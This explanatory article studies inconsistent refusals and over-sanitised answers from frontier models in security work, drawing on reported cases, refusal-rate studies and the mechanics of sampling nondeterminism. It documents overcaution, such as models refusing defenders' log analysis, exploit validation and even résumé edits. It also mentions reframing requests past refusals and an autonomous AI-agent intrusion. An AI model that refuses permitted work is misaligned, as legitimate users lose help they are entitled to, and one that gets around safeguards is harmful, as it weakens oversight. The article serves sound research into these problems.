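# Inconsistent refusals and over-sanitised answers from frontier language models in security work

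## What are inconsistent refusals and over-sanitised answers?

A large language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text to write ordinary language and computer code. Frontier models are the most capable at a given time. Security staff use them to read logs, examine malicious programs and look for flaws in software. Developers train the models and add filters to withhold help with cyberattacks, which causes two problems for legitimate users. An inconsistent refusal occurs when one request is refused but an identical or equivalent one is answered. An over-sanitised answer appears to help but omits or blurs technical detail that a legitimate task needs.

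### One request, four outcomes

An engineer works for a company that maintains a program for opening customers' invoices. She suspects that one function copies a field into memory without checking its length, so a badly formed invoice could crash the program or do worse. She gives the function to a model and asks for help confirming the vulnerability, a flaw that someone could use to break the program's security. She wants a proof of concept, which is a controlled demonstration, run on a test copy, that the vulnerability is real. Without one, she has little to show her colleagues. *Project Glasswing* (2026), an account by the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare of testing a new model on its own code, describes a suspected flaw with no working proof as speculation.

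The model may answer in full by pointing to the missing check, writing a small test that crashes the test copy, and proposing a repair.

The model may instead explain that unchecked lengths cause many problems, recommend validating all input and suggest a professional review. This answer is over-sanitised because it is accurate but doesn't tell the engineer whether her function has the flaw. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026), a study of requests from a student cyber-defence competition, calls generic guidance of this kind "degraded assistance" and counts it together with open refusals. There is good reason to separate the two, because someone who is refused knows to look elsewhere, whereas a vague answer can pass for a complete one, especially in an automated process that no person is reading.

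A refusal is a response in which the model or its provider declines to do the task. Campbell and colleagues distinguish hard refusals ("I can't help with that") from soft refusals, which add an explanation or refer the user to a professional. A trained refusal is one the model itself produces as a result of its training.

Finally, a safety filter may prevent the engineer from getting a reply from the model she chose. The filter is a classifier, a program separate from the model that sorts requests or answers into categories and can block or redirect them. Some providers use fallback routing, which sends a flagged request to a less capable model.

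According to *Cyber Verification Program*, a help page that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, updated in October 2026, every user of its generally available models can look for vulnerabilities in their own source code, but filters may interrupt "exploit validation". An exploit is code or a technique that uses a vulnerability, and a proof of concept is often a harmless exploit. The engineer is therefore allowed to look for the flaw, but filters may interrupt her when she tries to prove it exists.

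### Trained refusals and safety filters

A language model writes one small piece of text at a time. It computes how likely each possible next piece is, given everything before it, picks one and repeats. The likelihoods depend on the model's weights, which are the strengths of the connections between its processing units. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, explains that training adjusts these weights whenever the model makes mistakes on its examples. Programmers do not write out the model's behaviour, including its refusals, as a list of rules.

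The first stage of training, on a broad mass of text, gives the model its knowledge, including knowledge of attacks. Campbell and colleagues name two techniques that developers later use to train it to refuse. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare alternative answers and the developer adjusts the weights to make the preferred kind more likely. In constitutional AI, a model does much of the comparing, judging answers against written principles. If the people or the model doing the judging favour "I can't help with that" after requests that resemble attacks, the model being trained becomes likely to give that reply to similar requests, including the engineer's.

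Developers typically start with a detailed written policy and derive training examples from it, some written by people and some generated, according to *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026). In the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, OpenAI tells its models to follow instructions except in categories that require refusal or "safe completion", meaning help that stops short of dangerous detail.

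*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI trained this middle course into GPT-5. The model first learned from examples to choose among a direct answer, high-level guidance without operational detail, and a refusal with alternatives. Reinforcement learning then scored each response for safety and for helpfulness and multiplied the two scores, so a plainly unsafe answer scored zero however useful it was. OpenAI had found all-or-nothing refusal training brittle. Its earlier model o3 worked out the electrical details for igniting a firework compound when the question read like a technical exercise, but refused a blunter request for the same information. The middle course is a sensible fix, but high-level guidance on unchecked lengths may satisfy the policy without helping the engineer.

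A safety filter runs outside the model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), a post about the safeguards on one of the company's most capable models, describes the filters as smaller AI systems that detect potentially harmful requests or outputs during an interaction. It lists them separately from training the model to decline. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) likewise distinguishes training against clearly malicious requests, such as stealing credentials, from automated monitors that look for signs of suspicious activity.

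Because the filter is separate, a provider can tighten it, loosen it or switch it off for chosen customers without changing the model. With the filter off, the model's trained behaviour remains. Cloudflare received Anthropic's Mythos Preview without the additional safeguards of publicly available models, and the model still refused some legitimate research. Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run on their own machines, also have only their trained behaviour unless the user installs a filter. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that their safeguards are easier to remove.

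A filter's block and a trained refusal can look the same to the user, but they have different remedies. If a filter keeps blocking a customer's requests, the customer can apply for verified access, a provider's programme that relaxes some restrictions for vetted security users. Lifting the filter does not remove a refusal that the model learned in training.

### Two errors, and a third problem

Over-refusal, also called false refusal, is the refusal of a legitimate request. Harmful compliance is giving help that the provider's policy says should be withheld. Because over-refusal is judged by the user's purpose and harmful compliance by the provider's rules, a refusal can follow the policy exactly and still be an over-refusal. For example, Anthropic lists penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a system to find its weaknesses) among the things Fable 5's filters should catch.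 It acknowledges that this is part of security professionals' daily work, but expects to block it until it can better limit access to people it trusts.

An invented example shows how the errors trade off. Suppose 1,000 people ask for help with vulnerabilities, 950 defenders and 50 attackers, and a filter scores each request's danger from 0 to 100. Defenders and attackers ask for similar things, so their scores overlap.

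| Rule | Defenders refused | Attackers helped |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse at a score of 70 or more | 50 | 10 |
| Refuse at a score of 50 or more | 200 | 3 |
| Refuse one request in five at random | 190 | 40 |

Lowering the threshold from 70 to 50 stops seven more attackers but also turns away 150 more defenders. No threshold can remove both errors while the two groups' scores overlap. Removing both would require a score that separates attackers from defenders more cleanly.

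Providers knowingly block some harmless requests in order to stop more harmful ones. Anthropic sets its filters to trigger on requests that it knows are likely benign, a band it calls the "safety margin", and it made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than in any earlier launch. When it later retrained a filter to stop one way around its safeguards, it acknowledged that the new version would flag harmless coding and debugging more often. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* therefore tells users that a block does not by itself indicate a violation. Providers also choose how readily the model itself is trained to refuse. The Next Web's *OpenAI paused a model over cyber risk on Friday* reports that OpenAI built GPT-5.6-Cyber to refuse fewer of the riskier requests and offered it only to vetted users.

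A wide margin is easier to defend than it looks from the raw counts. Answering defenders helps a great many people a little each, whereas a small fraction of attacks causes a disproportionate share of all damage, as Linder and colleagues point out. Helping one attacker may therefore do more harm than delaying 150 engineers. It may also do less harm, if the attacker could have found the same help with any search engine, and we can't tell which is true by counting errors.

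Inconsistency is a different problem, as the last row of the table shows. The random rule refuses almost as many defenders as the strict threshold does, yet it helps more than ten times as many attackers. Real models are far less arbitrary, but every decision that depends on chance, or on a detail unrelated to risk, moves them closer to that result, and a provider cannot justify the extra over-refusals as necessary for safety. An attacker who is refused can also ask again and may get an answer.

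One measure of inconsistency is the flip rate, the share of prompts that receive more than one kind of decision over repeated runs. A low flip rate does not prove that a model's decisions are good, since a model that refused every prompt would have a flip rate of zero. Researchers often sort large numbers of responses with a judge model, a language model that labels other models' responses, for example as refusal or compliance.

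### Why defence and attack look alike

Security work shares vocabulary with crime. Malware is software written to damage, spy on or take control of a computer. The payload is the part of an attack that has the intended effect once the attacker has got in. Command and control is the channel an attacker uses to direct the machines they have taken over.

A malware analyst takes a captured program apart to learn what it does, so she has to ask about its payload and its command and control. A vulnerability tester tries exploits on systems whose owners have agreed to testing. An incident responder reconstructs a break-in from what the intruder left behind, which may include the intruder's tools. All three paste hostile material into their requests because they work on it. Campbell and colleagues give the example of a defender who asks "how does this persistence mechanism work?" Persistence is the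 means by which an intruder keeps access after a restart, and someone planning an intrusion could ask the same question.

A dual-use request is one whose answer would serve both defence and attack. OpenAI gives the example "find vulnerabilities in my code", since the results could be used to repair the code or to break into a system. According to Anthropic, the legitimate case differs from the harmful one in who is doing the work and under what authorisation. A typed request does not establish either, even if it says "my code".

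This is also the main argument for restriction, because a rule that helps everyone who claims to be a defender also helps attackers who make that claim. Criminal groups and state-associated attackers already use general-purpose AI in their operations, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* leaves open whether they or defenders will gain more from it. OpenAI concedes in *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) that no system can guarantee it will prevent all misuse without severely harming defensive use.

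Campbell and colleagues object that restrictions burden defenders rather than attackers, because attackers can switch to tools that aren't trained to refuse, while defenders inside organisations stay with the restricted ones. This objection is strong when freely available models already give the same help, but much weaker for abilities that only the restricted model has. Anthropic applies roughly this distinction in one part of its policy. It aims to stop Fable 5 from finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models could not find. It regards other vulnerability finding as low risk, though its safety margin still blocks a good deal of it.

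### When a different answer is justified

Two similar requests can deserve different answers. Linder and colleagues describe a series of requests that contribute progressively more to an attack. Scanning a private codebase for syntax errors contributes nothing, and scanning it for common security flaws contributes a little. Adding an instruction to write an exploit for any flaws found supplies a main component of an attack, and adding a further instruction to find targets on the internet and use the exploit against them completes most of it. A model that helped with the first two requests and refused the last would be responding to real differences in how much they contribute to an attack.

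Even a small difference between two requests can be relevant. The same researchers compare two requests for a way to make software start automatically, one on an ordinary Windows computer and the other on a Cisco network device. Three standard schemes for classifying attacks put both in the same category, but human experts rated the Cisco request as riskier, more technically demanding and less common among legitimate users. Who is asking can also matter if someone has checked. A vetted customer may get an answer that a stranger does not because the customer has backed up their claims with evidence.

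In a harder case, Linder and colleagues gave three frontier models two requests for the same actions: searching a company's cloud storage for files likely to hold passwords, downloading them and erasing the logs. Only the preamble differed, and all three models refused one version and complied with the other. The researchers call this an undesired inconsistency because an openly malicious preamble changes the stated purpose but not the technical substance. By contrast, under OpenAI's policy, as Yuan and colleagues report it, a clear statement of harmful intent is reason enough to refuse even information that would otherwise be allowed.

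The two positions differ less than they seem to. Hardly anyone gains by falsely confessing to a crime, so a confession is real evidence of intent, whereas a harmless tone is poor evidence because an attacker can easily adopt it. On that view, the compliance needed justifying rather than the refusal, since experts had judged that the actions would contribute meaningfully to an attack and have little defensive benefit unless further context explained them.

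A different answer to the engineer with the invoice program would be justified if she asked to run her test against another company's live server, or wanted a version that security software could not detect. Repeating the same request doesn't justify a different answer, and neither does changing the environment but not the code or the task. Yet one such change was enough to turn a refusal into agreement when Cloudflare tested Mythos Preview.

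## What have security teams reported?

Cloudflare's account of testing Mythos Preview is one of several that security teams and engineers published in 2026. They range from a company's report on its own testing to one engineer's angry blog post, and two describe refusals during a real attack.

### Cloudflare and refusals by the model itself

Anthropic invited Cloudflare to use Mythos Preview under Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access to the model. By the time it published its account on 18 May 2026, Cloudflare had run the model on more than fifty of its own code repositories.

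Cloudflare automated most of this work by building a program that split the search into narrow tasks and gave each one to an agent, a model that works through several steps and can use tools. Usually about fifty agents ran at once, each looking for one kind of attack in one part of the code. They could routinely demonstrate a flaw by writing a proof of concept, compiling it and running it.

Cloudflare reports that a model refused to look for vulnerabilities in a project, then agreed after an unrelated change to the project's environment. In another case, the model found and confirmed several serious memory bugs (errors in how a program uses its working memory, like the unchecked length in the invoice program) but refused to write a demonstration exploit. It gave a different answer when Cloudflare framed the request differently. Cloudflare adds that even an unchanged request could get different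 results from one run to the next.

If the answers vary between runs anyway, a refusal followed by an agreement doesn't show that changing the environment made any difference. A model that refused such a request half the time by chance would refuse and then agree in a quarter of all pairs of attempts, whatever anyone changed in between. Cloudflare does not report how many times it asked before and after the change. Its example is good evidence that the decision was inconsistent, since the code and the task stayed the same, but poor evidence about the cause.

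The memory bugs raise a different problem, because a policy could reasonably allow a model to search for bugs but restrict it from demonstrating them. The inconsistency is in what happened after Cloudflare reframed the request, and even that depends largely on what the new framing added.

Mythos Preview came without the usual filters, so Cloudflare could attribute these refusals to the model itself. It concluded that the refusals were real but too inconsistent to serve as a complete safety boundary, and that any capable cyber model on general release must have further safeguards. It reached this conclusion even though the model had refused some of Cloudflare's own legitimate work. The conclusion seems right as far as it goes, since attackers can rephrase their requests too.

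### Complaints about Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 as a public, limited version of Mythos with added filters. Flagged requests go to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The next day, Franceschi-Bicchierai (2026) collected complaints in *Cybersecurity researchers aren’t happy about the guardrails on Anthropic’s Fable*, an article for the technology news site TechCrunch. The security researcher Valentina Palmiotti found that Fable rejected anything "tangentially cyber related", including a request to read a blog post.

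Matt Suiche, another security specialist, told TechCrunch that asking for secure code was enough to trigger a downgrade to a less capable model, because the system treated the request as cybersecurity work rather than good programming practice. He suspected that the filter reacted to keywords. A classifier can also learn to rely heavily on vocabulary, and a user would find it hard to tell such a classifier from a list of banned words.

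Other early reports fit his suspicion. A user filed a bug report because Fable 5 would not help edit the résumé of an application security architect, according to *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts*, a press report from the same month. Such a résumé is full of the field's terms, but editing it would not help an attacker. The filters also affected topics outside security. When a reporter asked some simple questions about cancer for Business Insider's *Anthropic Claude Fable 5 Safeguards Block Requests on Cybersecurity* (2026), Claude switched to Opus 4.8 and told him so.

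Few of these accounts include counts. *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5*, a post by the security company Pixee, reports that when the tester Jamieson O'Reilly set Fable 5 to attack targets it had not seen before, the system sent all 181 turns to Opus 4.8. The post calls the routing "deterministic on content, not probabilistic".

If those turns were independent trials, the result would imply that the filter catches more than 98 per cent of such requests. They probably were not independent, since an agent's later turns usually include the earlier ones, and a filter may keep reacting to the same material. All 181 also came from openly offensive work. The count is good evidence that Fable 5's filter treated requests of that kind consistently, but it doesn't show how the filter behaved near the boundary, where Suiche's request for secure code lay, or rule out that it also blocked harmless requests such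 as editing a résumé.

Pixee also relays Anthropic's figure that the filter fires in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions. That is a low rate for the general public, but the rate for security teams could be much higher. If 2 per cent of all sessions were security work and the filter interrupted every one of them and no others, the overall rate would be only 2 per cent.

In June the US government placed export controls on Mythos and Fable, partly because of a report that users could get around the safeguards, according to OODA Loop's *How AI guardrails are impeding the work of offensive cybersecurity researchers*. Fable 5 returned to the public on 1 July.

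The complaints that followed in July came mainly from offensive researchers, who look for ways to break into systems. In *Хочешь проверить эксплойт — сначала докажи ИИ, что не злодей*, written for a Russian security news site, Antipov (2026) reported that ChatGPT and Claude could refuse to analyse how someone might exploit a bug even when the product's owner had authorised the work. An anonymous researcher quoted in *IA e cybersecurity* (2026), Blasting News' Italian account of the dispute, said the models were almost unusable for offensive research without verified access.

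Chris Thompson, head of the security company RemoteThreat, made the complaint closest to inconsistency in the strict sense. According to Blasting News, he found that the restrictions varied incoherently and could change from one day to the next. Such changes are plausible, since Anthropic had already retrained one of Fable 5's filters, but random variation in the answers could give the same impression. To tell the two apart, a tester would have to send the same request many times on each of several days. If the answers varied as much within a day as between days, the provider need not have changed anything.

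Giuseppe Cali, whom the Italian account also cites, did not have these problems because he used AI only for the early stage of reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code). He did not automate the search for bugs or have a model write advanced exploits. His experience is consistent with Cloudflare's report of the memory bugs, in which the model helped with analysis but stopped at the exploit, though two cases are limited evidence.

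### Refusals during an attack

In July 2026 an autonomous system of AI agents broke into part of Hugging Face's widely used platform for sharing AI models and datasets. According to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, the attack began with a malicious dataset, which ran code on a machine that processes uploads. The intruder then collected credentials and spread through several internal clusters over a weekend.

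Hugging Face wanted to use language models to analyse an attacker's log of more than 17,000 events, too many for people to read quickly. The models were meant to reconstruct the timeline, identify the credentials that the intruder had touched and separate real damage from decoys. Hugging Face first tried frontier models from commercial providers. The analysis required sending them large volumes of real attack commands, exploit payloads and traces of command and control, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests. In Hugging Face's view, those safeguards "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker".

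Hugging Face moved the work to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own machines, so the attacker's data and the stolen credentials never left its systems. It reports finishing in hours what would usually take days. Fortune (2026) cites a report that GLM-5.2 was on a par with Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Z.ai had released the model only in mid-June, so it would not have been available if the attack had come two months earlier.

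In its disclosure, Hugging Face named no provider and wrote that it was not arguing against safety measures on hosted models. A later report from the company did give names. According to a Fortune article of 29 July (2026), Hugging Face had first tried Anthropic's Opus and Fable models, which "refused a large part of that work". The phrase implies that the models did some of the work, but it is unclear which part.

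The filter may have done exactly what its designers intended. Someone running the attack might also paste in commands, payloads and stolen credentials, for example to ask why a step had failed. Hugging Face was the victim, but nothing in the log could prove that.

The case also tells us little about whether criminals gain an advantage by switching to unrestricted models, though it has been used as evidence that they do. On 16 July, Hugging Face did not know which model had powered the attack, and it contrasted an attacker bound by no usage policy with a defender whose requests were blocked. OpenAI has since acknowledged, Fortune reports, that a combination of its own models drove the incident, including one it had not yet released. *Opus Outshines Even Fable, Inside the Hugging Face Hack*, an issue of the AI newsletter The Batch, calls the attack accidental.

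That newsletter reported that its author's own team had recently had an experience similar to Hugging Face's. In August, Cisco Talos, Cisco's threat-research group, used the term "safety penalty" for the friction created when safeguards meant for the general public obstruct security work. *ИИ отказался расследовать инцидент. Фильтры безопасности начали мешать разбирать реальные атаки* (Antipov, 2026), a summary of the Talos post, includes an example in which Claude refused to read another AI agent's code.

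OpenCode, which makes an open-source coding agent, met refusals later in the process. On the weekend of 17 and 18 October, attackers broke into an older system connected to its online console. Some users had stored API keys there, secret codes that let a program use a paid service at the owner's expense. About 1.4 per cent of console users were affected, and some reported bills of more than $1,000, according to Playtech's *Hackerii au atacat un instrument AI folosit de programatori* (2026), a Romanian account based on TechCrunch's reporting.

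Dax Raad, a co-founder of OpenCode, described a 48-hour attack that forced the team to keep its own AI agents running throughout. He wrote on 18 October that the frontier models had at first helped with the investigation, then started refusing. According to the Korean broadcaster SBS's *해킹 방어 돕던 AI, 악성코드 조사 들어가자 "협조 못해"*, which relays a report by the American outlet Axios, the refusals began when the investigation reached code that might be malicious. OpenCode then obtained verified access through an OpenAI programme called Daybreak Blue.

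Refusals are more disruptive when they come partway through an incident response. Hugging Face encountered them when it began its log analysis and could change its plan. A team whose models stop helping halfway through already relies on them and must find a replacement while the attack continues.

*Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026) describes a smaller case from November that follows the same pattern. The engineer techtipsy asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to look for easy security improvements in a product he was building. It found an oversight that needed a one-line fix, but when he told it to go ahead, the safeguards stopped the work. He had run into the problem before, when he wanted to know whether attackers could adapt a published proof of concept for use against his own services, so that he could protect them. The older model that Claude offered instead also resisted.

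### The cases compared

| Case | Task | What refused or intervened | What varied | What the account records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare, May | Find and demonstrate flaws in its own code | The model itself | Environment, framing and run | Two described refusals, no count |
| Fable 5 users, June | Write secure code, read a blog post, edit a résumé | Filters, at least where users saw a switch to Opus 4.8 | Possibly the vocabulary | Individual complaints and bug reports |
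| O'Reilly's test of Fable 5 | Attack fresh targets | A filter | Nothing: 181 of 181 turns went to Opus 4.8 | A count of turns |
| Hugging Face, July | Analyse an attacker's log | Provider safeguards, exact layer unclear | The model: GLM-5.2 did the work | More than 17,000 events, but no count of blocked requests |
| Offensive researchers, July | Analyse and test exploits | Unclear | The day, according to Thompson | Statements to the press |
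| OpenCode, October | Investigate a break-in | Safety restrictions, exact layer unclear | The stage: help first, refusals later | A co-founder's posts |
| techtipsy, November | Fix a flaw in his own product | Safeguards, exact layer unclear | The stage: the flaw found, then the work stopped | One blog post |

Most of these cases are evidence of over-refusal, though people often cite them together as proof that the models are erratic. OpenCode's models changed their response after the material had changed. A filter that always blocks suspected malware, and nothing else, would produce what Raad described. It would also produce what Hugging Face reported, because those requests were full of attack material from the start. Only Cloudflare reports different decisions on the same code and task. Thompson's complaint also suggests inconsistency, but gives less detail.

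If a model consistently over-refuses, users can learn which requests it refuses and plan around them, or ask the provider for an exemption. They can't plan around inconsistent refusals, because a request that works in a trial one day may be refused the next.

### What case reports cannot show

Cloudflare's account and Hugging Face's first disclosure show that refusals happened, but neither gives the number of requests sent, so readers can't calculate a refusal rate, let alone a flip rate. Without a refusal rate, they can't tell whether refusals would make a model useless for an investigation (ten in 20 requests, for example) or would only be a nuisance (ten in 10,000).

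Public reports are also self-selected. An engineer whose request goes through has no reason to post about it, and Cali's trouble-free experience became public only because someone was already reporting on complaints. Harmful compliance is even less visible, because an attacker who gets an answer is unlikely to complain. Public complaints therefore make the safeguards look stricter than they are, and they cannot show how many attacks the safeguards prevented.

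Many of these accounts come from companies with something to sell. Cloudflare points out that its own products apply the defensive principles it recommends. Hugging Face, which hosts open-weight models, advises defenders to have a model ready that they can run themselves, though that advice would be sensible from anyone. The AI companies also have interests, because a reputation for caution is useful to them and verified access brings in customers. These interests don't make the accounts false, but they do affect which ones people repeat.

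In July the technology investor David Sacks cited a report that Kimi K3, a Chinese model, had fixed 15 critical security bugs after OpenAI's and Anthropic's models refused. He used it to argue against limiting American models on tasks that Chinese ones handle. SiliconANGLE (2026) traced the figure to a single developer who had used Kimi K3. Without access to the bugs and the wording of the requests, no one else can check whether the American models refused all 15, or whether they would have refused again on a second attempt.

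It is often impossible to tell whether the model's training or a separate filter acted. Most of these accounts use the word "guardrails", which can mean either. Users can tell when the system notifies them that it has switched models, but it does not always do so. When Fable 5 launched, Anthropic chose to conceal its interventions against one kind of use, the development of rival frontier models, according to the press report that listed the early bug reports.

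Even without a filter, a refusal can be hard to distinguish from a lack of ability. Cloudflare ran other frontier models through the same program and found that they would identify an interesting bug, describe it thoughtfully and then stop, without showing whether anyone could exploit it. The company attributed this to weaker capability and may well be right, but a model trained to avoid exploits could stop at the same point.

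Cisco Talos advises organisations to monitor how often their models refuse. A useful log would record every request, including successful ones, with its exact wording, the model version, the time and any notice of a block or a switch. If OpenCode had kept such a log, it could have resent an early request that had succeeded. If the model had answered again, that would have suggested that the suspicious code caused the later refusals. If it had refused, something else had probably changed.

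## Why can the same request get different answers on different runs?

If OpenCode had resent one earlier request, a single reply would have been weak evidence, because a language model's answers depend partly on chance. A model that refuses a request one time in ten may happen to refuse it the one time somebody checks. Software picks each word partly at random from the model's list of candidates. Tiny rounding differences in the calculations, which can depend on how busy the provider's server is, can also change the answer.

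### From scores to words

The pieces of text that a model writes, called tokens, are words or parts of words. To find how likely each one is to come next, the model first gives every token in its vocabulary a score. The softmax formula turns the scores into probabilities:

p(i) = exp(s(i) / T) ÷ Σ exp(s(j) / T)

Here s(i) is the score of token i and p(i) is its probability. The sum runs over every token j in the vocabulary, so the probabilities add up to 1. T is the temperature, a setting that controls how much of the probability goes to the highest-scoring tokens. Sampling means picking the next token at random according to these probabilities.

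Suppose the engineer with the invoice program asks for her proof of concept, and the model can begin only with "I can't", which leads to a refusal, or "Here", which leads to an answer. If the refusal scores 2 points higher, its probability is 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−2 / T)), where T is the temperature. If she repeats the same request at a temperature of 1, exp(−2) is 0.135, so the model refuses about 88 per cent of the time and answers about one time in eight. At 0.5, dividing by T doubles the gap to 4 and exp(−4) is 0.018, so the model refuses about 98 per cent of the time and answers about one time in 56.

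| Score gap | Refusals at temperature 1 | Refusals at temperature 0.5 | Refusals at temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points in favour of refusing | 88% | 98% | 100% |
| 0.2 points in favour of refusing | 55% | 60% | 100% |
| 2 points in favour of answering | 12% | 2% | 0% |

Lowering the temperature makes the model give its more likely response more often. If it is only very slightly more likely to refuse a legitimate request than to answer it, as in the middle row, a temperature of zero turns a refusal that happens about half the time into one that happens every time.

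The first few tokens matter most because the model generates the rest of the answer from the text so far, including its own opening. An answer that begins "I can't" is most likely to continue with an explanation or apology, while one that begins "Here" is most likely to continue with code. A model can still switch between refusing and complying partway through, but a small difference at the start usually determines the rest of the answer. Reasoning models write out a long chain of working before they answer. This spreads the decision over many tokens, so an early difference in the working can lead to a different conclusion.

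The random picks come from a generator that turns a starting number, called the seed, into a random-looking sequence of numbers. In the engineer's case at temperature 1, the generator might produce a number between 0 and 1, and the software would choose the refusal if the number was below 0.88. One seed might produce 0.31, which leads to a refusal, and another 0.93, which leads to an answer. Fixing the seed repeats the same pick, which is useful for testing, but the pick is still arbitrary.

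Customers often cannot change these settings. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 accepts only its default temperature of 1. DeepSeek's documentation for its reasoning model states that setting a temperature causes no error but has no effect. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) reports that a test in June 2026 confirmed this. A security team using such a model can't make it more consistent by lowering the temperature.

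### Why temperature zero is not enough

At a temperature of zero, the softmax formula would divide by zero, so the software skips it and always takes the highest-scoring token. Because this method, called greedy decoding, involves no random choice, the same request should in principle always produce the same text.

In practice, the same request often gets different answers because computers store numbers with a limited number of digits and round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 post by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, gives an extreme example. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 disappears in the rounding. Subtracting 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. A model's scores come from very long sums, so adding the same numbers in a different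 order can change the scores slightly.

A slight change in the computed probabilities is enough to change an answer when two tokens are nearly tied. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran four small models with greedy decoding on 12 combinations of processor type, number of processors and batch size (the number of requests processed together). In one example, a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75 per cent and "have" 43.91 per cent on one set-up. On another, "have" led by 46.65 per cent to 46.64, and the two answers diverged. Reasoning models had more of these near-ties. One reasoning model's accuracy on the same mathematics test had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across the 12 set-ups.

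Yuan and colleagues attribute the changing order of the additions to the many calculations that a graphics processor runs in parallel, whose timing can vary. Thinking Machines Lab argues that this is not what happens when a model generates text, since repeating one large multiplication 1,000 times on the same processor gives exactly the same result. It attributes the change to batch size instead. Servers process several users' requests together, and for speed the software splits up the sums differently for small and large batches. Batch size depends on how many other people are using the server, so their traffic can affect the engineer's answer.

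To test this, the company asked Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at a temperature of zero. It got 80 different texts, and the most common appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, they diverged: 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". The company then replaced the relevant routines with versions that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 texts came out identical. This is strong evidence for the company's explanation, at least on its own set-up.

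The repair makes the model slower. In a separate speed test of 1,000 short answers from a smaller model, the time rose from 26 seconds to 42, even after some improvement to the new routines. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports a smaller average slowdown of about 34 per cent in SGLang, a program for running models that also lets users set a seed for each request. Neither method guarantees the same answer everywhere. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) points out that results can still differ between types of processor, so a provider with several types in its data centres would also have to deal with those differences.

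Rounding seems to change a model's wording much more often than it turns an answer into a refusal. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) repeated a set of prompts with greedy decoding and found that only 12 to 58 per cent of responses matched exactly from one run to the next, but the decision whether to refuse changed in only 1.0 to 4.3 per cent of cases.

The changes also nearly cancelled out, so the average results hardly moved. *The Uncontrolled Variable* (2026) likewise recorded baseline rates of 51, 54 and 53 per cent for one model in three runs at temperature zero, although the model's individual responses varied. A benchmark that reports only an average can therefore look reproducible even when some users get a refusal one day and an answer the next.

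### How often refusals flip

*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2026, revised from a 2025 version) is the most detailed study of refusals across repeated runs. Larsen sent 876 harmful prompts from two standard collections to four open-weight models. Each model received each prompt 20 times, with five seeds at each of four temperatures (0, 0.3, 0.7 and 1), for a total of 70,080 responses. A judge model labelled each response as a refusal, partial help with warnings, or compliance.

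Larsen's Safety Stability Index is the share of a prompt's 20 responses that have the most common label. A prompt with 16 refusals and four compliant answers scores 0.8, and one with 20 refusals scores 1. Larsen counts a prompt as unstable if it scores below 0.8. The flip rate is a blunter measure because one differing response in 20 counts as a flip.

Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, had a flip rate of 32 per cent when a larger Llama model judged the responses. Of all prompts, 14.3 per cent were unstable, and the other 17.7 per cent had a clear majority result with occasional exceptions. The model refused 83 per cent of the time overall, but that figure does not show how many prompts could be either refused or answered.

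Larsen compared all four models with a different judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku:

| Model | Mean stability index | Flip rate over all 20 runs | Flip rate over 5 runs at temperature 0 | Flip rate over 5 runs at temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.965 | 18.4% | 4.9% | 12.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.944 | 27.3% | 5.1% | 23.6% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.938 | 27.7% | 12.0% | 18.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.938 | 26.3% | 9.2% | 22.8% |

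Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 increased the average flip rate over five runs from 7.8 to 19.4 per cent. The mean stability index fell only from 0.977 to 0.942, because most prompts got the same decision at every temperature. The extra randomness mainly affected a minority of prompts that were already close to the boundary between answering and refusing.

A model's wording can vary between runs without its refusals also being random. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) tests a method that selects some prompts before sampling starts and answers them with greedy decoding, so they get the same refusal with every seed. In 207 of 210 comparisons with ordinary sampling, the method kept more of the refusals that greedy decoding would have given. This would help if those refusals were correct, but if greedy decoding wrongly refused the engineer, she could no longer get an answer by trying again.

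### How the judge changes the result

Larsen had a Llama judge and a Claude judge label the same responses from two models, and they agreed on 89.1 per cent of them. The most common disagreement was over responses that the Llama judge labelled as refusals and the Claude judge labelled as partial help. Llama 3.1 8B's flip rate on the same responses was 32 per cent with one judge and 27.3 per cent with the other.

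When he kept only the responses on which both judges agreed, the flip rate for those two models fell from 26.8 to 17.5 per cent. Judging errors probably explain only part of this drop. Judges disagree most about borderline responses, and a model whose answers vary between runs produces more of those, so the test probably removed some real variation as well.

A judge can also create a false flip by labelling identical responses differently. At temperature zero, Qwen 2.5 gave five identical responses to each of 154 prompts, yet the Claude judge labelled nine of those sets inconsistently. For Llama, it did so for one of 643 such sets. Larsen had left the Claude judge at its default temperature of 1, so its labels depended partly on chance. Testers can avoid much of this by giving identical responses the same label.

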